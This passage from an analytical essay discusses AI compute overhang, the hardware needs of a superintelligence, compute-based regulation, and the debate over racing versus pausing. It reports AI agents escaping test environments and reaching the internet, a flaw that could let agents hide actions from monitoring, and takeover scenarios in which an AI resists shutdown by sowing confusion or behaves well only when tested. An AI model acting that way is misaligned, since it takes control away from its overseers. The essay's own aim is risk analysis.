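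The incident provides much less evidence about whether an AI could survive on hardware of its own. To escape, an AI would need to copy its parameters to another host, keep control of that host and avoid the people looking for it. Reaching another company's systems is at most part of this. Colgan and colleagues say that some agents seem able to transfer quickly to almost any device. This is most plausible for the program that surrounds a model, which stores an agent's instructions and notes and can call the model over the internet. Such a program is small enough to run on a cheap laptop, but it stops working when the company that runs the model cuts off its access.

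### Christiano on switching AI off

In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano discussed why people might fail to switch off a dangerous AI. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one private citizen against the US military. He thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high.

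His argument about shutdown is mostly about people. An AI that wanted to undermine human control could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing it (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A large shutdown requires many people to cooperate, and the AI could disrupt officials' attempts to organize one.

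This argument applies to both hardware cases, though not equally. Confusion about who is at fault could delay a decision about a single cluster for weeks, but a few people could carry out the decision once it was made. Removing copies from millions of machines would take the cooperation of millions of owners, some of whom would believe the AI.

Christiano also expects the AI to be widespread. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he suggested the world could have billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything in four years. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, by late 2030 it will be almost 400 times as large as at the end of 2025. A billion systems could then have about eight H100s' worth of computing each. His forecast therefore assumes that one system needs very little hardware,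 so it would not hold for a superintelligence that filled a cluster.

However, he doesn't think keeping an AI in one place would be enough to control it. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people with very little chance of controlling it. In the lectures he warned that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Scarce hardware gives people time to examine a system, but that time would be less useful if the system behaved well only during the examination.

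Christiano also thought the time to act could be short, because AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. He said the world's "brakes" may already be "not good enough", and that developers should stop training larger and smarter models until they have a reliable way to slow down later. One of his reasons is that someone might steal a dangerous model from a company that had paused.

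He uses the Hugging Face incident as a small model of a takeover. In his view, it lacked two escalations. The agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks humanity might find it hard to recover if a much stronger model did the same thing. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists some ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might get the score it wanted and lose interest in further control, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage.

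Steckler, who also takes the incidents seriously, doubts that they are early signs of AI overthrowing governments by force. He thinks seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest, and would rather they worked on the harm that poorly controlled AI could do well short of a takeover. The incidents can't settle his disagreement with Christiano, because they involved computer systems and the two disagree mostly about what an AI could do with weapons, robots and soldiers.

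### Surviving without people

An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and its supply of new chips unless it could produce them without human help. Its ability to do so depends partly on how much hardware each mind needs. An AI that needed people to maintain its hardware would still have reasons to take control of them, but little reason to kill them.

Byrnes imagines an almost empty world with one AI server, a solar cell and one robot that the AI controls remotely. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, and the number of robots keeps doubling as they build more. He later noticed, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that this would not work if each robot needed something like 10,000 high-end GPUs for real-time control. Ten thousand RTX 4090s use about 4.5 megawatts, far more than one or two salvaged solar panels could supply. At that rate,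 all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could control only about 2,000 robots, which would have to maintain the power stations and data centres as well as build more robots. If each robot needed only one chip, the same stock could control 20 million.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level minds at human speed, because he estimates that each mind needs little computing power. If each needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run only 200,000 minds, which would have to replace every industry that makes chips, robots and electricity. Byrnes thinks that AIs with enough chips could rebuild these industries after very little preparation. Critics doubt that anyone could recreate a semiconductor industry from salvage, and having many minds would not be enough to solve that problem.

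In the supercomputer case, one superintelligence might have no spare computing power to control robots. But it could hand the work to simpler programs, since most of what a repair robot does wouldn't require even a human-level mind. The limit of 10,000 GPUs per robot would then apply only if ordinary physical work needed that much computation.

Scarce hardware also wouldn't protect people from an AI that was willing to wait. It could gain power first and let people spend decades building more chips and robots for it, until it no longer needed people. Byrnes considers this possible too, so he doesn't think an AI would have to be self-sufficient immediately to be dangerous. A large stock of chips would mainly shorten the time when the AI still depended on people and they had some bargaining power.

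## How long a hardware limit lasts and who can build the system afterwards

If the first superintelligence fills one of the world's largest clusters, its owner will have few or no rivals. That will change as engineers make the software more efficient and chipmakers sell more computing power for the same money. Unless a superintelligence needs more hardware than a PC can ever hold, the supercomputer case eventually becomes something like the desktop case, in which a great many people can run one.

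### From a cluster to a PC

If software and hardware improve at steady rates, the wait is

years = ln(hardware gap) / ln(yearly software gain × yearly hardware gain)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The hardware gap is how many times more computing power the first system needs than a PC has. A yearly software gain of 3 means that engineers cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third every year. A yearly hardware gain of 1.5 means that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report a slightly slower rate for AI chips, a doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

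The table assumes that hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and that the gap is a factor of a million, from 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The middle columns show when the system would run on hardware that costs as much as 1,000 or 10 H100s do today.

| Yearly software gain | Years to 1,000 H100s' worth | Years to 10 H100s' worth | Years to one gaming PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 23 | 34 |
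| 3-fold | 3.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 16-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The owner would lose its monopoly long before the system could run on a PC. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that price, many companies could afford a thousand H100s, and a university department could afford ten.

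### Why estimates of software progress differ

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only the main phase of training. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The two highest figures come from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

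The MIRI researcher sorted models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, then tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each score fell over time. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and the weighted average was almost 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the weighted average depends heavily on a few extreme cases. The researcher's overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

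Part of the difference is that the post measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because the leader has shown that the goal is possible and its model can generate training data for smaller ones. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, likewise allows that efficiency may improve faster for existing abilities than for new ones. Catch-up is the right measure of how long the first superintelligence would stay rare, although an owner who kept the system private would deprive rivals of the training data it could generate.

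A critic suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the objection. But the critic still thought the estimate too high, partly because many newer models need less training compute by reasoning for longer before they answer. Relying on longer reasoning is a serious problem for the forecast in the table, because a PC has little compute for running a model.

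Prices are a more direct guide to running costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, including the effect of better hardware. At that rate, a millionfold fall would take six to nine years. Some of the fall came from economic forces such as competition, which lower prices without reducing the hardware a model needs, so a millionfold fall in the hardware needed could take longer.

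AI-led research could make the wait much shorter. If AI researchers improved software ten times as fast, each year would bring ten threefold gains instead of one, and the nine-year wait for a PC would shrink to about 15 months.

The formula gives the wait for someone who has the latest software. Secrecy would make everyone else wait longer, unless the owner published the system or somebody stole it. Pilz and colleagues point out that frontier developers have published less about their methods in recent years, so new ideas reach outsiders mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, and independent discovery.

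### Whether small machines share the gains

All these rates could be too high for people with little hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements individually reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7.

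Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, so its advantage grew with scale. They extended this trend to the large training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, and added the gains from the Chinchilla rule and other improvements. The total efficiency gain was 3,360-fold at that scale but about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

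Over 11 years, those totals equal yearly gains of 2.1-fold and 1.3-fold. A millionfold gap would then take 12 or 20 years to close, instead of nine at the threefold rate.

The slower figure is too pessimistic for a gaming PC. An RTX 4090 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in two minutes and about 2.6 × 10²¹ in a year, which is a fifth of the amount that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. If the gain rises steadily with scale, someone who trained on one card for a year would get more than half of the 3,360-fold improvement. People who only want to run a model on a PC can get even more of it, because a large company can train the model for them.

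The evidence for this scale effect is also incomplete. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in data on past models and found it negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains don't depend on scale, but its dataset has too few frontier models of very different sizes to test that assumption.

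Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress when hardware is the limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If it succeeded, builders with little compute would benefit most.

Progress may not be steady either. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. A superintelligence might need a supercomputer for years and then, after one new design, run on a few chips.

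### How quickly others catch up now

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones on average, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. Its *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that the true gap is probably larger because companies don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

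According to Epoch AI's latest figure, from August 2025, anyone with a top gaming card, such as an RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In June 2023, for example, GPT-4 scored 1,275 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 scored 1,286 with 27 billion parameters, about 1.5% of GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion. Developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

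These lags are short partly because the hardware gap is small. If a frontier model needs dozens of times as much memory as a gaming card has, a year of progress may close the gap, but a millionfold gap would take far longer to close. With a gap that large, a short open-weight lag would make little difference, because almost nobody could run the published system.

### A few owners or thousands of builders

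While a superintelligence needs a giant cluster, governments can find everyone able to run one, but those few owners would have power that no one else could match. Scher and colleagues warn that a government could use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. The owner of the only superintelligence would be best placed to do this. Pilz and colleagues add that in a contest with one winner, such as a lawsuit, even a slightly better AI can bring large rewards. Regulators might be unable to stop the owner from using the machine against them, even if they knew where it was.

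In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that once researchers have developed the new method he predicts, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing where the big data centres are would then help governments only slightly.

With so many builders, even a very small risk from each could add up. If each of n groups has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

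1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20,000 groups each have a one in 10,000 chance, the combined chance is 86%. Three groups would each need a chance of about 49% to match that.

However, the groups' risks would not really be independent. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals, the first group to build one may cause the disaster, and the number of others that could have followed makes little difference. The number of builders matters most if careful people can build a safe system, because one careless or hostile group can then undo their work.

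Wide access would not spread power evenly either. When a PC can run one superintelligence, a company with a million times as much computing power can run a million. The PC's owner might be able to start a pandemic but could hardly compete with the company in business or politics. Byrnes also expects early leads to grow, since the first AI to take over some chips would become better at getting more. He doubts that a ban on closed-source AI would prevent this, because openness would speed up the takeoff and a small group with a few chips could ignore the ban.

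### Whether the largest owners could defend everyone

Pilz and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument. Better software and cheaper chips let more people reach a given ability (the "access effect"), but they also let everyone, including the leaders, do more with the same budget (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders should therefore discover dangerous abilities first and have some time to prepare defences before others catch up. Even if their AI could get no better, they could still run more copies of it, or run it faster.

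This could work well for computer security. A million copies could search the world's software for flaws and write the repairs before anyone with a PC found the same flaws. People would still have to install the repairs, and hospitals and power companies often can't do that quickly.

Extra copies would help less against a new disease. They might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients. Pilz and colleagues accept that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology. In their example, even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker AI had helped design. Governments might then try to stop attackers in advance by watching everyone who owns a good PC, which would again give a few people enormous power.

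The argument fits the supercomputer case much better than the desktop case. If it takes three to nine years before the system can run on a PC, its owner has that long to strengthen the world's defences. In Byrnes's scenario, a small group might build the system first, and the large companies would have no time to prepare. Once those companies learned the method, they could run far more copies, unless the first system had already seized their machines.

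Either way, people must be able to trust the defenders' AI. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a million copies on a company's cluster are more dangerous than one copy on a PC.

### Rules that count computation

Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" get the closest attention. According to the official guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), a model is presumed to pose this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and the European Commission can also designate other models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

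A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which dates from 2023. Raising it would keep attention on the largest models. But as software improves, developers can match the abilities of a 2023 model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP with much less computation. After three years, they would need only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP if software efficiency tripled each year, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP if it rose 16-fold each year. A regulator who wanted to catch every model with those abilities would have to lower the threshold while others were asking to raise it.

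Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose much stricter limits in an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Inspectors would trace chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The agreement would have to cover the whole world, because if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

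The table applies these limits to the earlier example of a cluster that trains for 100 days and to Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like AI.

| Training run | EU threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) | MIRI's ban (10²⁴ FLOP) | MIRI's limit of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s for 100 days: 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 170 times over | 1,700 times over | 12,500 times over |
| Ten H100s for 23 days: 2 × 10²² FLOP | 500 times under | 50 times under | Under |

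Both sets of rules would easily catch the large run. Under MIRI's agreement, the small run would legally need approval because it exceeds 10²² FLOP, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it. Sixteen H100s at full speed could pass 10²² FLOP in a week and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Rules on training also would not stop people from running a finished model on a PC if it had leaked and was able to run there.

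Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms, not just computation. They admit that new methods of building AI could make the agreement less effective, and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it. Byrnes sees little point in discussing restrictions on researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results, because he thinks governments are so unlikely to impose them. He also worries that campaigns against language models will help the people he considers most dangerous, the researchers working on alternatives, who can claim to be on the campaigners' side.

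Regulators could instead keep lowering the permitted amount of computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this as algorithms improved, and that would limit the computation used to run AI systems as well as to train them. In the supercomputer case, a limit on running AI systems could keep the system switched off even after training had finished. But each software improvement would bring the necessary limit closer to the power of an ordinary computer.

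*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI*, a forum post, discusses how low a hardware limit would have to be to be safe. Its author is almost certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not run a dangerous AI, because a normal human vocabulary would not fit in its memory. The author thinks the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, is probably safe too, because late-1990s desktops were about as powerful and nobody has built an AGI on one. The author considers IBM's Watson, a 2011 machine that performed 80 trillion operations a second, probably dangerous. An RTX 4090 graphics card is about as fast, though it has far less memory.

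People could also exceed the limit by connecting many permitted computers, so the author suggests setting it at least a thousand times below the dangerous level. By that standard, desktops would have to be substantially weaker than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Governments could probably stop the production of powerful new chips, since making them takes specialized equipment. Collecting the machines people already own would be much harder, and the author thinks an attempt might just create a black market.

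## Whether to build sooner so that less hardware lies idle

Limiting hardware is one way to keep an overhang from growing. Some people who worry about AI have proposed nearly the opposite, which is to build powerful AI as soon as possible, while it can barely run on the largest computers. On this view, each year of delay adds chips that a later system could take over at once.

### The argument for hurrying

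Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning already pointed this way. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum essay, turns it into a policy with three claims:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with sudden jumps.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon, because the overhang is probably smaller now than it will be later.
3. A year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so people should accept less time beforehand in exchange for a longer takeoff.

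The policy fails without the third claim, even if the other two are true. Suppose that hurrying starts takeoff in 8 years instead of 15, and makes it last two years instead of six months. People lose seven years of preparation and gain 18 months of takeoff, so hurrying helps only if a year of takeoff is worth nearly five ordinary years. It might be, because during a slow takeoff researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, and governments would know what they had to respond to.

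Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, adopted the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulations. In a footnote, he sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought that soon and slow was the "safest quadrant", partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". In another footnote, he welcomed the apparent need for huge amounts of computing power to build AGI, since the world would then know who was working on it.

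Altman also expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier. This is plausible if only a few companies can afford the hardware, but one reader of the forum copy thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made the race between companies worse.

Other readers were unsure what Altman meant by an overhang. In the comments on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one pointed out that if AGI came very soon, companies would still have most of their potential computing budget unspent, which sounds like a large overhang. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The second reading fits the definition used here, which counts only hardware that already exists. Unspent money is less dangerous because turning it into chips takes time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the build time of a gigawatt data centre at about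 two years.

### Thresholds and the AI's aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reply to this argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* They call hurrying "suicidal" because nobody is close to knowing how to make a superintelligence safe.

One of their objections is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual but quick by evolution's standards, and industrialization was quicker still. Other animals had no time to adapt to either. Similarly, an AI that took up much of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips. A thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people, could soon follow.

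Yudkowsky and Soares support this by comparing a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. If the data centre draws a gigawatt and the person 100 watts, the ratio is ten million to one. Some of that gap comes from the chips, and new chips take years to design and manufacture, but software could improve sooner. In the earlier example, a system that filled a cluster took anywhere from four months to centuries to reach the best possible software, depending on how fast improvements became harder to find. Building sooner would therefore give a long, gradual transition only if AI research gets harder quickly or has to wait for experiments.

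They also object that training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy, so the training hardware can run many copies once training ends. With today's methods this is a serious problem for Altman's argument, because the surplus exists whether developers build the system early or late.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object that developers grow AIs through training and don't know how to make them robustly care about what anyone intended. Growing AIs earlier doesn't solve that problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument for doing so "practically a non sequitur".

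That is a little too harsh, because Altman did give a connection. He expected a slower takeoff to leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the sort of progress he meant. But making a chatbot more obedient is much easier than giving a superintelligence safe aims, and what works on weak systems may fail on strong ones, particularly if they can detect when someone is testing them.

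Soares has also argued that alignment needs serial work, so hiring more researchers would not fully make up for the years lost by building sooner. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg used the same kind of bottleneck to explain why AI software might arrive late. If serial work limits research on AI's abilities, it probably limits safety research too, which is a reason to want more years before takeoff.

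### Hardware that already exists and hardware that money will buy

Byrnes has a different objection, that hurrying comes too late. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he grants that chips keep spreading to more owners, which makes AI harder to govern and lets it grow faster. But he argues that if a gaming PC can run a human-level mind, the overhang is already enormous.

A delay would still increase the amount of hardware available to a first superintelligence. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, down from an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Five years at the slower rate would multiply capacity by about 120. If each mind needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run 200 million minds, and five more years would raise that to 24 billion. Governments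 would have lost control of the technology long before the number reached 24 billion. If each mind needs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, five years would raise the number from about 100, at a few known sites, to a large population of 12,000.

Hurrying therefore helps most in the supercomputer case. But it also requires the most hardware in that case, because someone has to assemble an enormous cluster before they can build the AI.

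The stock of chips depends on how well AI is doing. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys is growing only 1.49-fold. Higher spending accounts for the rest, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over three years, that alone multiplies the computing power sold by almost five. Much of that money was spent because AI products worked, so releasing better products sooner can enlarge the stock of hardware that the policy is supposed to keep small.

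OpenAI has helped to enlarge the world's supply of computing hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a forum post, argued that Altman's plans to raise money for chip factories contradicted his concern about overhangs. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. The world's total tripled in 2025. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists a sudden increase in funding for computing as one possible cause of an overhang.

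Altman could answer that OpenAI uses its chips as soon as it gets them, so each increase goes into a somewhat better model that people can see and adapt to. This would remove some of the surprise, but OpenAI would still have the chips and could reassign them to a much more powerful system in a day. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the overhang was only ever an excuse. Altman's conduct shows that a company can use the argument to justify working faster without accepting that it also implies buying fewer chips, but it doesn't settle whether the argument was sound.

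### How large a jump a pause would cause

If building sooner keeps the overhang small, pausing should make it larger. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* draws this conclusion about a moratorium on large training runs, and opponents of a pause often cite it.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post that defends pausing, estimated the effect of a three-year pause. The commenter assumed three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing. Equal progress in algorithms would raise the multiple to 4,096, and doubling budgets each year would raise it to about 32,000.

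The hardware figure is much too high. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, a dollar buys only 3.3 times as much after three years. A better estimate for the largest training run multiplies three yearly rates:

jump = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × growth in software efficiency

Spending on the largest runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The table uses these rates to compare the end of a one-year pause in frontier training with its beginning, assuming that software improves threefold if research continues.

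| Spending during the pause | All AI chips in the world | Largest possible training run | Largest run, counting better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 2.6 times | 5.2 times | 16 times |
| Stays at the previous year's level | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Falls to half the previous year's level | 1.5 times | 0.75 times | 2.2 times |

Even in the top row, AI would be no further ahead than it would have been without the pause, but it could get there in fewer steps. A developer that trains a new model every six months would normally have gone from 1 to 16 in two steps of about fourfold each, with half a year to study the intermediate model. After the pause, it could go from 1 to 16 in one step.

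If spending falls by half, the first run after the pause would have to be smaller than the last one before it, unless the developer gave it a larger share of its existing chips. Software progress would still make the new model better than the old one, but only by about half a normal step on a logarithmic scale (a factor of 2.2, compared with 4 for a full step).

Spending probably wouldn't fall that quickly in a one-year pause, because most of the large data centres due to open during the year would already be under construction and customers would still want to use existing models. A longer pause would give investors more reason to leave. After three years, the jump would be about 3,800-fold if spending kept growing as before, and about 90-fold if it stayed level. The commenter's estimate is too high even if spending kept growing.

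*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that developers would catch up slowly after a pause, because the pause would reduce demand for the chips, chip research, algorithms, engineering tools and new researchers they would need. Some of the work would also still have to happen in sequence after the pause. Several commenters doubted that demand would fall much, since Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and businesses had barely begun to use the AI they already had. How much demand fell would depend on what the pause covered, since a ban on very large training runs would leave most of the chip market intact, but a ban on nearly all AI work would not.

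The post and one of its critics also drew opposite conclusions from the same chip shortage. The post argued that the shortage showed manufacturers were cautious even in a boom and would be more cautious in a pause. The critic thought it made a jump more likely, because it meant that a lack of hardware was holding AI back and that AI would benefit from any hardware that accumulated. Both can be true, because a shortage shows that extra chips would be useful but is little evidence of how many chips manufacturers would make if their largest customers stopped expanding.

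A pause could give people more time overall even if it made takeoff faster. If a three-year pause shortened takeoff from two years to one, they would gain three years before takeoff and lose one during it. The pause would be worthwhile unless a year of takeoff was worth more than three ordinary years. People who argue for hurrying would make the opposite trade, giving up years before takeoff to gain time during it. Disagreements about pauses are often mainly about how many ordinary years a year of takeoff is worth.

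### The search for earlier overhangs

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for cases where something external stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. It found no good example in several hundred graphs, mostly from 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies.

The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engines kept improving and the jet engine appeared. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

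The graph for fibre-optic cables had exactly the expected shape, a pause followed by a return to the old trend, but the pause came from the technology itself. Engineers had to make three changes at once for the next generation to work. AI Impacts also looked at American Prohibition, which banned alcohol while industry in general became more efficient. People drank less after it ended than before it began, so there was no sign that the cost of alcohol had suddenly fallen. The discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* includes a possible partial case, the tonnage of the US navy between the world wars, but no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

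One explanation is that temporary bans rarely end completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not come back.

The history makes a full return to trend look less likely, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mostly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a halt. Racing cars are similar to AI in this respect, since their speed depends largely on the engine. But they used almost none of the world's jet engines, so a halt in racing could not slow engine development. AI companies buy a large share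 of advanced chips, so a halt in AI would slow chip development. It would slow it less if the companies stopped only training and kept buying chips to serve customers.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI said this pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, though it held back its largest planned run for longer.

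The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Stopping internal use matters for software progress as well as for security. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers had been doubling their spending on coding agents roughly every month, so for 11 days they couldn't use the best versions of a tool they increasingly relied on.

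Neither pause was long enough to create a noticeable overhang. The largest possible training run grows fivefold a year, which is about 5% in 11 days and 6% in two weeks. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

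Chip production continued, and the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. Neither newspaper's account of the September pause mentions a halt to OpenAI's data-centre construction, and a company that expects to resume in days has no reason to stop building. If such a pause lasted a year, the hardware would grow almost as fast as in the top row of the table.

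These cases show that a developer can stop, do useful security work and restart without a dangerous jump. They are poor evidence about a long pause, because 11 days is too short for investors to leave, for new data centres to fill with unused chips, or for rivals to catch up.

### Limits on chips, training runs and algorithms

How a restriction affects the overhang depends on which inputs keep growing while the restriction lasts. The table uses the same yearly rates as before.

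| What stops for a year | AI chips | Software efficiency | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 2.6 times | Up to 3 times | Developers can use both gains in one large step |
| Chip production | No growth | Up to 3 times | No sudden jump, because factories need time to restart |
| Algorithm research | 2.6 times | Little growth | Any new method has more hardware to run on |
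| All three | No growth | Little growth | The overhang is about as large as before |

Limiting only training runs enlarges the overhang the most. Software might improve less than threefold, since some advances work only at large scale, but smaller experiments would continue. In a 2023 post, Altman suggested that leading developers might eventually agree to slow the growth of the compute they use to create new models. By his argument, they would also have to slow their purchases of chips.

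Such a limit could also change what researchers work on. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* worried that researchers would turn to methods that are harder to make safe than language models, whose reasoning people can partly read. The commenter also saw a possible benefit, because developers might put more effort into building useful systems around existing models without making the models themselves harder to understand.

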